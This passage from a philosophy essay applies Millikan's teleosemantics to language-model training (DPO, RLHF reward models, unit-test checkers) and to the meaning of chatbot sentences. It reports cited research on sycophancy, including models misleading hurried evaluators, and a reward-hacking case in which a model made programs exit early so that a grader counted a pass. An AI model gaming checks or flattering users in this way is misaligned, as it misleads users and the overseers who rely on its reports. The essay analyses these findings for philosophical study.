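The Mars example shows that the model's states don't keep up with changes in its surroundings. On Millikan's theory, they can still have content. A frog on Mars would strike at drifting grit, and its signals would be false because their content was fixed on Earth. Many human beliefs don't keep up with the world either. Someone who learned at school that Canberra is the capital of Australia would go on believing it if the government moved and nobody told them.

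Millikan's theory also does not require that a system's own survival depend on what it represents. Suppose a handler hides drug samples and rewards a dog for sitting down beside them. The handler's beliefs about where the samples are determine when the dog gets a reward, but if the handler gives the dog no cues, the dog's state represents drugs, because the dog can smell drugs and cannot detect the handler's beliefs. A language model is in a less favourable position than the dog, because the text it learned from carries information both about the world and about what people believe.

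### A question that every judge gets wrong

To separate truth from belief, suppose one training question asks which planet is nearest to Earth on average, and every judge believes it is Venus. The correct answer is Mercury. Venus comes closer to Earth than any other planet does, but it spends much of its time on the far side of the Sun. The judges rank "Venus" above "Mercury", so DPO makes "Venus" more likely. If the log-ratios change as they did for Canberra and Sydney, the loss again falls from 0.693 to 0.513.

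The four positions imply different contents for the state that leads the policy to answer "Venus":

| Position | Content of the state | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Venus is the nearest planet on average | No |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | People believe that Venus is the nearest planet on average | Yes |
| Cojocariu | Nothing about planets, since only the judges have a connection to them | Neither |
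| Grindrod | Nothing about planets, since post-training can't supply such content | Neither |

Millikan's theory doesn't settle the choice between the first two as easily as the choice between food and small, dark, moving things. On most questions the judges were right, so the states that matched the facts also matched the judges' beliefs. On the question about Venus, only a match with their beliefs reduced the loss. If the policy's function is just to favour the answers that judges prefer, then a match with their beliefs explains all its successes, without reference to facts about planets. For the same reason, the word2vec vector for "king" represents facts about text, not royalty.

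The case for worldly content needs a different account of the function, and Millikan's notion of a derived function offers one. In the example, the developers ask for rankings by truthfulness. Suppose they also keep this training procedure and reuse it on new models because models trained this way have given true answers. Producing true answers is then a proper function of the procedure, and the states it shapes inherit that function, much as the chameleon's pattern inherits its own. A Normal condition for the procedure to work is that the judges' beliefs are true. On the question about Venus their beliefs are false, so the resulting state misrepresents the planets. Word2vec differs because no comparable process kept its scoring step for producing vectors that were right about kings.

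This account gives the state the content that Coelho Mollo and Millière's position implies, but only if developers keep the procedure because it produces true answers. Companies may also keep a procedure because users enjoy talking to the model it produces. In that case, the states might have the function of matching what users like to hear, and the first position would lose much of its support.

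Real rankings are also less orderly than the imagined ones. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had people compare unfamiliar texts and then secretly swapped their recorded preferences. The participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. This is a problem for both of the first two positions, because if people don't notice that their rankings have been swapped, the rankings may not express stable beliefs, let alone true ones. But the result doesn't show that the original choices were random.

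Developers can also use other language models as judges. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, found that such judges confuse agreement with quality. When the judges had learned to accept a claim, they rated a bare assertion of it 6 or 7 out of 7 for persuasiveness. The researchers identify DPO as the training stage that most amplifies this bias. The judges' rankings for truthfulness may well depend on their prior views too, in which case training on those rankings would favour states that match those views.

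Worldly content might also arise without help from the developers' aims. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* argues that in many contexts we should expect systems to track the truth as a means to other goals. A policy that must satisfy many judges on thousands of questions might do best by working out what is true, then adjusting its answers to match the few errors that most judges share. The part that made this adjustment would need its input to match the facts, much as the later layers of Othello-GPT need the encoded board to match the position. One could test this by training a model on rankings with planted errors and checking whether it computes the true answer before replacing it with the judges' answer.

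The right content may also be one that neither of the first two positions describes. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models with such unusual histories might have partly "alien" contents, which don't correspond to human concepts. For example, a state might match what well-informed people would accept after a short discussion, which is not quite the same as the truth or what anyone currently believes.

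### Two identical networks with different histories

If the content of the state behind "Venus" depends on why training kept it, then we can't determine that content by inspecting the network alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière show this with a thought experiment they call Lucky Pre-Training. One model, *M*<sub>1</sub>, goes through pre-training and post-training as usual. Another, *M*<sub>2</sub>, goes through pre-training only, but by an extraordinary coincidence ends up with exactly the same weights.

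Both models answer "Venus" with the same probability, and every probe or edit has the same result on both. But no ranking by truthfulness has affected *M*<sub>2</sub>. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that if a state of *M*<sub>1</sub> owes its worldly content to preference training, the corresponding state of *M*<sub>2</sub> lacks that content. *M*<sub>2</sub> could still have whatever worldly content pre-training can provide, perhaps in limited domains such as board games.

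Suppose pre-training did not select for true answers to questions about planets. *M*<sub>2</sub>'s output policy then has only the function of predicting text, and its state for this question represents that "Venus" is likely to come next. If most people who write about the question make the same mistake as the judges, that state is true. The identical state in *M*<sub>1</sub> is false, because *M*<sub>1</sub>'s output policy has the function of giving true answers. The two policies have the same wiring and differ in function only because of their histories.

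If an untrained network's random weights happened to match those of *M*<sub>1</sub>, it would also answer "Venus", but nothing in its history would make this answer a success or a failure. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even a brief period of fine-tuning would begin to give the network's states functions.

Someone who asks *M*<sub>2</sub> about the planets might object that its history makes no difference to them, since they get the same wrong answer either way. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) develops this objection into a rival theory. A system has a "deployment function" if people design, deploy or use it for some purpose, and a component's function is whatever it does that contributes to that purpose. People needn't know how the component works. For example, Roman concrete resists seawater because of the structure of its minerals. The Romans knew nothing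 about that structure, but on this theory the minerals still had the function of forming it. If people use *M*<sub>2</sub> to answer factual questions, its state for Venus is false in the same way as *M*<sub>1</sub>'s. The paper argues that this theory suits researchers who study the insides of networks, because they usually want to explain how a model performs its current tasks.

The theory makes content depend heavily on the user. If a pollster used *M*<sub>1</sub> to find out what most people think about the planets, the same state would represent popular opinion, and that representation would be true. On Millikan's theory, a new use changes content only once some process has kept the model because it succeeded in that use, as with word2vec's vectors in a search engine. The two theories therefore stop disagreeing about *M*<sub>2</sub> once developers keep it because its answers are true.

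Suppose training has shaped an output policy to give true answers. The state that leads it to answer "Venus" then represents that Venus is, on average, the planet nearest to Earth. That state is false, even if every judge ranked "Venus" first, because Mercury is nearer on average.

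## A reward model that scores the answers

Unlike DPO, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts a second network, the reward model, between the judges and the policy. The reward model scores each answer the policy writes, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model responds to every new answer during training, it looks more like a consumer than the judges, who don't.

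### From raters' choices to a trained policy

Suppose a user writes, "I'm fairly sure that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Is that right?" A model produces two answers, the false "Yes, that's right" and the true "No, they can remember things for months", and human raters choose the one they prefer. Developers collect many such choices.

They then train the reward model to predict the choices. *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models* (2024) describes the common design, which gives a whole text a single number, and newer designs that score parts of it separately. If *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of answer *y* to question *x*, the predicted probability that raters prefer *y*<sub>1</sub> to *y*<sub>2</sub> is

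σ( *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>1</sub>) − *r*(*x*, *y*<sub>2</sub>) ).

If "Yes" scores 1.5 and "No" scores 0.5, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability that the rater prefers "Yes" is 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the rater chose "Yes" and 1.31 if the rater chose "No". Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other answers to the same question.

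In the last stage, developers usually freeze the reward model and train the policy π. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to increase the average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log ( π(*y*|*x*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*|*x*) ).

As in DPO, π<sub>ref</sub> is the reference model, and β determines how costly it is to move away from it. Suppose the two goldfish answers are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5:

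| Probability of "Yes" | Average score | Cost of moving away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.88 | 1.38 | 0.16 | 1.22 |
| 0.99 | 1.49 | 0.32 | 1.17 |

The total is highest when the probability of "Yes" is 0.88. Training has made a false answer much more likely, and if most raters prefer it, nothing in the procedure has malfunctioned.

### What the reward model takes in

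The policy computes many activations while writing "Yes, that's right", but the reward model receives only the question and the words of the answer, from which it computes its own activations. Two policies could encode facts about goldfish in entirely different ways and still get the same score for writing the same words.

On Millikan's theory, the reward model is not a consumer of the policy's activations. In *What has Natural Information to do with Intentional Representation?* (2010), she imagines a perceptual system that encodes the height of a step as eight inches while the legs step up only seven. Whether perception or the legs made the mistake depends on the code that selection or learning led the two systems to share. No such code connects the policy's activations to the reward model. The training algorithm uses the reward model's score to strengthen or weaken the computations that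 produced the answer, which affects the policy's later activations, but the reward model takes no part in that step.

The reward model could still be a consumer of the answers. It passes the history test, since training shaped it, and the variation test, since it scores different answers differently.

The success test is harder. A reward model succeeds when its scores predict what raters choose. When the policy writes something false, the reward model can therefore succeed by scoring it low if raters dislike it or high if they like it. A beaver that dives at a false splash wastes energy, but a false answer doesn't harm the reward model.

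The reward model's success depends on its scores matching raters' preferences. If the reward model is the consumer, the content of a high-scoring answer is therefore "raters would prefer this". This is an odd result, because a low-scoring answer would then correctly represent that raters would not prefer it, and an answer would be false only when its score did not match the raters' preferences.

The score is a better candidate for that content. In this part of RLHF, the reward model is the score's producer, and the training algorithm uses the score. Under a simple mapping rule, if one answer's score exceeds another's by *d*, the odds that raters prefer the first are e<sup>*d*</sup> to 1, so a difference of 1 represents odds of about 2.7 to 1. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) adds that the score reflects the task as well as the preference, so the same text scores differently as a summary and as an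 expansion.

The cooperation test also counts against treating the reward model as a consumer. Artiga explains in *Signaling without Cooperation* that receivers must gain something from a signal, because otherwise they would evolve to ignore it. A frozen reward model can't learn to ignore anything, since only the policy adapts.

Artiga discusses a similar one-sided relationship between fireflies. Females of the species *Photuris versicolor* imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that approach. The predator's flashing evolved to exploit the males' response, which had evolved to suit the flashes of their own females. A frozen reward model is in roughly the males' position. It learned to score from earlier answers that raters had compared, and the policy then learns to elicit high scores from it.

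The relationship becomes more balanced if developers repeat the cycle. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a procedure in which they can collect more data during training and use it to improve the reward model. Artiga requires only partly shared interests, so a regularly updated reward model might pass the cooperation test. Even then, its updates would reward it for predicting raters' judgments, not for receiving accurate answers.

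### The reward model as a breeder

*Models don't get reward*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, although no dog has ever received a biscuit. Similarly, the score determines how training changes the policy's weights, but the policy never receives the score as an input.

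A commenter on the essay warns against taking the analogy too literally, because training changes one network gradually rather than choosing among all possible networks. If two policies would earn the same reward, training is less likely to reach the one whose slightly less competent versions would do very badly. This affects which policies training can find, but it doesn't make the reward model a user of the policy's states.

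A dog breeder selects which dogs reproduce, but the consumers of a dog's internal states are inside the dog. Ordinary RLHF is better described in the same way. The consumer is the output policy, as it was in DPO, and the reward model matters because it helped determine which of the policy's responses survived.

We can't tell what selected states represent just from knowing who selected them. A pointer breeder keeps the dogs that stand still and face a hidden bird. It would be strange to say that a pointer's state represents the breeder's approval, even though that approval determined which dogs had puppies. Williams makes a similar case for the world-directed reading of RLHF. Pre-training favours probable continuations, but raters may judge whether an answer is helpful, honest and harmless, so the policy can acquire the task of giving true answers.

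### Red light and hungry predators

Pietroski's story of the kimu seems to support the opposite conclusion. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that occurs in response to red. These kimu enjoy B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

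Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red. A kimu may never have seen a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will go to it. But on Millikan's theory, B represents places without snorf, because the match between B and those places explains the kimu's survival.

Millikan accepts this result. She distinguishes the properties that cause a representation from the properties it represents, and gives the example of tortoises that walk towards anything green on the desert horizon. Green light causes their response, but the response has helped tortoises because green things are often edible. She asks what could represent food if a state caused by green light can't. Carolyn Price defends her by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Karen Neander's theory implies instead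 that B represents red, because the kimu's visual system has the function of responding to red.

A policy might have a state that occurs when a user sounds confident and makes the policy more likely to agree with the user. Confident wording here corresponds to red light. On Neander's theory, the state represents confident wording, while on Millikan's it represents the raters' preference for agreement, because that preference made agreeing successful in training.

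The same reasoning can apply to a state that responds to the truth. If a state occurs exactly when an answer is true, and training kept it because raters preferred true answers, then truth plays the role of red light and approval plays the role of a place without snorf. The state would represent that raters would prefer the answer, even though it had never responded to a false one.

Withrington proposes a rule for animal signals that blocks this kind of result. A signal represents something only if that thing both explains the benefit of responding to the signal and helps cause the sender to signal. The absence of snorf doesn't cause B, so it doesn't qualify. If we extended the rule to networks, a rater's preference for a new answer wouldn't qualify either, because nobody has read the answer when the state occurs.

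### What the policy can detect

Millikan's own theory limits content differently. A signal can represent only conditions that its producer has some sign of, as in her reply about infected flies. This also explains why a pointer's stance can represent a bird, which the dog can smell, but not what the breeder will think, which the dog has no sign of.

In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez examines this reply using another of Neander's examples. A male hoverfly chases any shadow that looks like a female's, although mating succeeds only if the female is fertile. Millikan argues that the male's signal represents a female, not a fertile female. The shadow makes it more likely that a hoverfly is female, but not that a female is fertile.

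One could apply the same test to a policy. Suppose its training questions produced 1,000 answers, and a certain state was active for some of them:

| Kind of answer | Number | State active |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred and true | 400 | 240 |
| Preferred and false | 100 | 60 |
| Not preferred and true | 200 | 20 |
| Not preferred and false | 300 | 30 |

Eighty percent of the preferred answers are true, whether or not the state is active. So once we know that raters prefer an answer, knowing that the state is active doesn't help us predict whether the answer is true. But raters prefer 67% of the true answers overall, and 92% of the true answers for which the state is active. By Millikan's test, this state represents preference. A state that was active for most true answers and few false ones, whatever the raters thought, would represent truth.

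Martínez objects that the test depends on an arbitrary starting point. Of all 1,000 answers, 60% are true, compared with 74% of those with the state active, so the state does carry information about truth. Likewise, the shadow makes it more likely that an arbitrary hoverfly is a fertile female. Martínez sees no principled reason to ignore this comparison. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, also thinks that Millikan's theory leaves too many candidates. Artiga doubts that we can remove many of them by treating poison as something that would have prevented success, so that its absence needn't be part of the explanation.

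Martínez's objection is strong against the claim that a state carries no information about truth. It is weaker against a comparison of two rival contents, because the table lets us vary truth while holding preference fixed, and vice versa.

What a policy can detect also depends on the question. A user's wording often reveals what they would like to hear, but signs of the truth come from what people have written, and for an obscure question there may be none. Content about truth is therefore most plausible on familiar subjects where raters checked the answers. On obscure subjects, the policy may have been able to detect only signs of approval.

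### When score, preference and truth separate

There is also a third possible target, the score itself. *It Takes Two* (2024) traces "reward hacking" to differences between a reward model's scores and people's actual preferences. If a reward model overrates long answers, for example, the policy will learn to write long answers that raters don't want. The three contents for the state behind an answer then separate:

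| Answer about goldfish | "This would score highly" | "Raters would prefer this" | "This is true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction that raters like | true | true | true |
| Agreement that raters like | true | true | false |
| Padded agreement that only the reward model favours | true | false | false |

During training, a high score was enough to strengthen a response, so the most proximate explanation seems to favour the first content. But a reward model is a substitute for raters, fitted to their choices. If developers keep using it because it predicts those choices, a match between score and preference is a Normal condition for the whole procedure, and the policy's states can inherit a function from that procedure, as they could in DPO. The step from preference to truth is less secure, because it also requires that developers keep the procedure because it gives true answers and that the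 raters' beliefs are usually right.

Evidence that people don't always prefer the true answer goes back at least to 2023. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. In the data used to train such systems, agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. A reward model for Claude 2 preferred an answer that endorsed a user's misconception over a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that came with a helpful explanation over the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it still preferred the endorsement 45% of the time.

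Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the model better at convincing them but no better at the tasks. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 on programming problems. Wrong answers could earn reward without any obvious flattery because the evaluators didn't have time to find the mistakes.

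A public example is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days because it flattered users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery. The withdrawal was also a form of selection, since OpenAI rejected a policy that had scored well on the company's rewards. If developers regularly reject policies for giving bad answers, they strengthen the case that the surviving states have functions beyond winning approval.

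Later in 2025, Cheng, Lee and colleagues reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. Participants also rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that language models used as judges also confuse agreement with quality, so replacing human raters with them doesn't remove the problem.

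### What behaviour can show

Suppose a policy corrects the myth about goldfish when a user asks a neutral question, but agrees with a user who states the myth confidently. This sycophancy shows that the user's opinion affects the answer. Ignorance can't fully explain the agreement, because the policy answered the neutral question correctly.

We can't tell from the behaviour what the state behind "Yes" represents. It might falsely represent that goldfish forget everything after three seconds, or correctly represent that raters would prefer agreement, and the policy could write the same words in either case. Similarly, Pietroski's red flag shows only that red attracts the kimu, which Millikan never denied.

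An experiment with the video game CoinRun, which *Models don't get reward* also discusses, makes the difficulty clearer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to the left, the agent still ran to the right. Its state may have represented that the coin was on the right, which was now false, or only which way right was, which was still true.

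In CoinRun, training rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, and running to the right worked because the coin was there. On Millikan's theory, this favours interpreting the agent's state as representing the coin's position, which makes the state false when the coin is moved. When raters reward a language model for agreeing with the user, whether or not the user is right, agreement works because the raters prefer it. This favours interpreting the model's state as representing the raters' preferences, and that representation may be true. Both systems appear to make a mistake, but only the agent's state misrepresents anything.

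For this reason, Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the training data bears more directly on content than their tests of the finished assistants. It provides evidence about which match explained the policy's past successes. Combining it with probes of the policy's activations, on answers where preference and truth differ, would provide stronger evidence. But a probe can find information that the model's answers don't use, as Laubrock's study of authorship showed.

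### Rewards from automatic checkers

Developers can also replace the reward model with a program that checks each answer. In programming tasks, the checker might run the policy's code on unit tests, which compare its outputs with the correct ones, and give a reward of 1 if the code passes every test and 0 otherwise. The reward then doesn't depend on whether a rater likes the code or believes that it works.

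A checker of this kind is even less like a consumer than a reward model is, because it applies a fixed rule and has not been shaped by training. But selection by a checker connects a policy's states more closely to something outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can favour states that track the world whenever criteria from outside language influence what it rewards. A program's behaviour when it is run is such a criterion.

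The target is still not quite what the user wants. Suppose the policy is asked to write a program that finds the largest number in a list, and every test uses positive numbers. Its program starts with 0 as the largest number so far and replaces it whenever it meets a larger one. The program passes every test but returns 0 for a list containing only −3 and −1. The policy's state is true if it represents that the program passes the tests, but false if it represents that the program finds the largest number in any list.

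Policies can also learn to get the reward without solving the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a model that learned during training to make the program exit before all the tests had run, which the grading system counted as a pass. The response succeeded because of a fault in the checker. So if training kept a state because it produced this response, that state would represent that exiting this way earns a pass, and would not represent anything about whether the code works.

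Checkers for mathematics differ in how much they depend on people's beliefs. A checker that compares the policy's final answer with a stored answer will reward a mistake if the person who wrote the stored answer made the same mistake. A proof checker verifies each step by formal rules, so its reward matches the truth more reliably, although the formal statement may still fail to express what the user meant. A proof checker therefore supports content about mathematical truth better than a reward model trained on people's opinions of proofs.

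When a user says that goldfish can't remember things for months, an output policy selected by a reward model may answer "Yes, that's right." The state that leads the policy to give that answer represents that raters would prefer it. If raters would rather learn that goldfish can remember things for months, the state is false, even if the reward model gives agreement a high score.

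## A chatbot's sentence read by a person

Raters and reward models judge a chatbot's answers, but most answers go to someone who wants to act on them. Suppose a traveller in Ely asks a chatbot when the last train to Cambridge leaves that night. The chatbot replies, "The last train leaves at 23:10." The traveller finishes dinner, reaches the station at 23:05 and catches the train. The representation here is the sentence on the screen, not a state inside the network. The chatbot is its producer and the traveller is its consumer.

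### How words and grammatical forms survive

Millikan treats the parts of a language as tools that people keep copying because they work. In her 1984 book, she supposes that speakers keep using a word or form only as long as cooperating partners react to it in a stable way. If hearers never thought of trains when they heard "train", speakers would stop saying it, and if speakers said it at random, hearers would stop thinking of trains. English speakers say "train" because earlier speakers did, and another sound would have worked as well.

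The stabilizing function of a word or form is the effect that keeps speakers using it and hearers responding to it in a stable way. According to *The Language–Thought Partnership*, this effect must serve the purposes of both often enough to sustain that pattern. They need to share only an immediate interest. When a car dealer truthfully tells a customer that a car has had one owner, the dealer wants a high price and the customer wants a low one, but both want the customer to believe the statement.

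Grammatical forms have stabilizing functions too. The function of imperatives is to get hearers to comply, and the function of declaratives is to give hearers true beliefs. If declaratives usually gave people false beliefs, hearers would stop believing them, and speakers, including liars, would have little reason to use them. But the form can survive many lies and mistakes, just as the blink reflex has survived even though most blinks keep nothing out of the eye.

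Millikan points out in her 1995 paper on pushmi-pullyu representations that people copy words and syntactic forms, but not usually whole sentences. The chatbot's sentence "The last train leaves at 23:10" therefore gets its content from parts that people have used many times, whether or not anyone had written the whole sentence before.

### What the sentence represents

A declarative sentence does its job by means of a mapping rule, as a bee dance does. For sentences like the chatbot's, the rule is roughly:

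"The last *v* leaves at *t*" → the last *v* on the route in question leaves at time *t*

Replacing "23:10" with "23:40" changes the time the sentence represents, and replacing "train" with "bus" changes the vehicle. Hearers who interpreted such sentences by this rule have formed true beliefs when the vehicles named left at the times given. The content of the chatbot's sentence is therefore that the last train from Ely to Cambridge that night leaves at 23:10.

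Three of the four tests for a consumer are easy for the traveller, who learned long ago to form beliefs from statements like this one. They would have skipped dessert if the sentence had given an earlier time. Such statements have also helped them catch trains because the times were right. The fourth test, cooperation, is harder to pass because no chatbot existed when they learned to read.

The sentence can be false even if the traveller gets home. If the train leaves at 23:15, they will still catch it, but only because the mistake happened to be harmless. If another train leaves at 23:40, the sentence is false because the 23:10 isn't the last train, though the traveller may never find out.

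This derivation doesn't depend on the model's activations. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, make a similar point by imagining three chatbots that produce the same dialogue. In the first, people secretly write the replies; in the second, a simple program stitches them together from retrieved passages; and in the third, a neural network generates them. Stone and Stojnić hold that the words mean the same in all three cases. The state that leads a network to write "23:10" might represent only that this token is likely to come next, or that raters would prefer it. That representation could be true even if the sentence is false.

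### Do a model's words belong to the lineage?

All this assumes that the chatbot's words are English words, with the same history as a station clerk's. Grindrod doubts that training gives a model's internal states content, but argues that its sentences have content anyway. Unlike an animal's perceptions, a sentence can get its content from a language that already exists. For Millikan, a word gets its meaning from its history rather than from any accompanying thought. Grindrod proposes that a word is meaningful on a given occasion if its stabilizing function helps explain why it appeared.

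An ant crawling over a beach might trace the words "The last train leaves at 23:10". Its path would have been the same if nobody had ever spoken English, so the function of "train" doesn't explain it. A language model, by contrast, learns from texts in which people used words for their purposes. If "train" had never helped anyone talk about trains, people wouldn't have written it in those texts, and the model wouldn't write it now.

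Grindrod also contrasts large models with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. If "noon" most often follows "at" in its training text, the bigram model will write "noon" after "at" whether the sentence is about a train, a wedding or a bank. A large model predicts words from much more of the text. Grindrod thinks that to do this it has had to analyse the factors that lead people to choose each word. It captures them as latent variables, quantities that don't appear in the text but help to predict it. On this view, a word's function helps to explain why a large model produces it, but not why a bigram model does.

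The blog post *LLMs and meaning (again)*, a reply to Grindrod, questions this contrast. Bigram models and large language models both estimate probabilities from the frequencies of words in a body of text. Large models also have hidden states, but sensible answers are not enough to establish that these states capture meanings. The post cites the strange errors that models make as evidence that they group words differently than people do. It concludes that anyone who finds meaning in a large model's output should also find it in a bigram model's output.

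The post is right that good answers alone don't reveal what a model's states capture, although experiments like those on Othello-GPT can sometimes test this. But Millikan can accept its conclusion about bigram models. A bigram model also takes its words from texts in which people used them for their purposes, so "train" in its output has the history that Millikan's theory requires. If it writes "The last train leaves at noon", the sentence is about a train and is probably false. The ant's trail is different because it copies nothing. On her account, a large model is much better at producing true sentences than a bigram model, but both can produce sentences with content.

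Grindrod's stricter condition would exclude the bigram model, but it would also make the meaning of every chatbot sentence depend on unsettled questions about the network. Grindrod acknowledges that, in a large model, a word's function enters the explanation in an unusual way, through the analysis of a huge number of past uses.

### Evans's producers and consumers

Grindrod also applies a theory of names that the philosopher Gareth Evans set out in his 1982 book *The Varieties of Reference*. Evans uses "producer" and "consumer" differently from Millikan. Each name has a naming practice, a body of information, some of which may be false, that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers can encounter and recognise the bearer, so they can add information to the practice. Consumers only draw on what others have contributed. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle"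 but still uses it to refer to Aristotle.

On Grindrod's version of this theory, a chatbot is a consumer of the name "Ely", while the traveller, who is in the city, can be a producer. Their roles are the other way round in Millikan's sense:

| | Millikan | Evans |
|---|---|---|
| What someone produces or consumes | a sentence | information associated with a name |
| Chatbot | producer | consumer |
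| Traveller in Ely | consumer | producer |

As evidence that models store the information in naming practices, Grindrod cites studies in which models such as BERT and GPT-2 did well at identifying whether a name stood for a person, a place or an organisation, without specific training for the task. Models can also answer questions about the bearer of a name and rephrase or expand their answers.

Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in a naming practice, mainly because many names have more than one bearer. Grindrod drops this requirement and suggests that other facts, such as how the conversation continues, could determine which bearer a name refers to. Grindrod's claim that models are only consumers seems to suit text-only models, but a model that can identify Ely station from a photograph has at least some of the recognitional ability that Evans expected of a producer.

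### Does meaning require an intention?

Stone and Stojnić present the debate about chatbots as a conflict between three claims: that chatbots' sentences are meaningful, that a sentence is meaningful only if its producer has suitable communicative intentions, and that chatbots have no such intentions. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever reject the third and argue that ChatGPT is a full linguistic agent with beliefs and desires. Stone and Stojnić reject the second, and so does Millikan.

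Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the first. They begin with ambiguous words. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, as everyone else can see. They think most people would judge that Sita has said something false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They then extend the argument to all words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, and on their view only a speaker's intentions and beliefs can connect it to the conventions of one of them.

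These intentions needn't be conscious plans. When Sita is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers that the F train goes to West 4th Street and that this station is near the university. She counts as intending to communicate these beliefs because they explain what she says. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that nothing comparable happens in a language model. It picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so it might output "23:10" on one occasion and "23:40" on another. They add that the same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and cannot detect that its vectors stand for words.

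On their account, the traveller gives the chatbot's sentence an "ersatz meaning" by treating it as if a competent speaker had written it. This can still be a good way to learn things. If a chatbot writes that a bat is a mammal that can fly, a reader will sensibly take "bat" to mean the animal, because that reading makes the sentence relevant and likely to be true.

Stone and Stojnić reply that intentions don't fix the meanings of people's words either. Someone in a quiz who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae might say "rats" by a slip of the tongue. The answer is then false, not meaningless, and the speaker loses the point. Similarly, a doctor might accidentally send a nurse the message "Don't forget the test at 4pm", meant for the doctor's child. A nurse who gives a patient a test at four o'clock has followed the instruction, although the doctor never intended to give the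 nurse that instruction.

Stone and Stojnić hold that the word a person has uttered depends on which item their language system selected, and that the item's history of use determines its meaning. In the quiz, the speaker's system selected the word for rats. Their view also explains the judgment about Sita, because her system selected the word for the animal. The two examples therefore don't conflict, and neither shows that the selection must be an intention.

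Hattiangadi and Schoubye are closer to Stone and Stojnić than their conclusions suggest. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is a connection between an internal representation and what someone says. For Stone and Stojnić, selecting a word is also a causal process inside the speaker. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether a language model contains states that distinguish one meaning of a word from another and affect what it writes.

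The vector for "bat" that enters a model's first layer is the same whether the text is about animals or cricket, but later layers compute activations that depend on the surrounding words. This weakens the case made by Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who argue that a model encodes the word as the same vector in both contexts. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the two senses of "racket", pushing some occurrences towards words such as "tennis" and "serve" and others towards "din" and "banging". They cite studies which found that networks like BERT encode fine distinctions between word senses. Such states are not necessarily intentions, but they undermine the claim that models cannot tell the senses apart.

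Hattiangadi and Schoubye's strongest argument concerns an imaginary language, English*, with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. They assume that text in both languages has the same statistics, so a model trained on English* would end up with the same weights as one trained on English and write the same sentences. They conclude that models are sensitive only to stand-ins for meaning. One might doubt that such a language is possible, since the statistics of a text depend partly on what people use it to talk about. But even if it is possible, Millikan's theory implies that the two models' identical sentences would differ in content. The words of the model trained on English* would descend from English* words, so its sentence "The last train leaves at 23:10" might be about the price of apples. Similarly, two identical networks can have states with different contents if their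 histories differ.

### Which train, and on what night?

The chatbot's sentence doesn't mention Ely, Cambridge or the date. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a speaker's intentions generally settle such details, so in a chatbot's sentence they would be unsettled unless the user's question supplied them.

Stone and Stojnić think that rules of discourse settle what pronouns refer to, even for human speakers. Their evidence includes an example from the linguist Andrew Kehler: "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People hear this as a mistake in which "her" refers to Reagan, although it would be more charitable to take it as referring to Thatcher. If the speaker's intention decided the reference, people should easily get the charitable reading, especially once the speaker had explained what they meant. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the parallel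 structure of the two clauses forces the pronoun to refer to Reagan.

The traveller's question can also supply the missing details. The chatbot's sentence answers a question about trains from Ely to Cambridge that night, so it is about those trains. This works less well if the traveller has asked about two routes at once. A clerk might have had one of them in mind, but a chatbot may have no equivalent. Grindrod regards such cases as unresolved and is drawn to the idea that a word can have several contents on one occasion, only one of which is determined by a speaker's intention.

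### The designers' intentions

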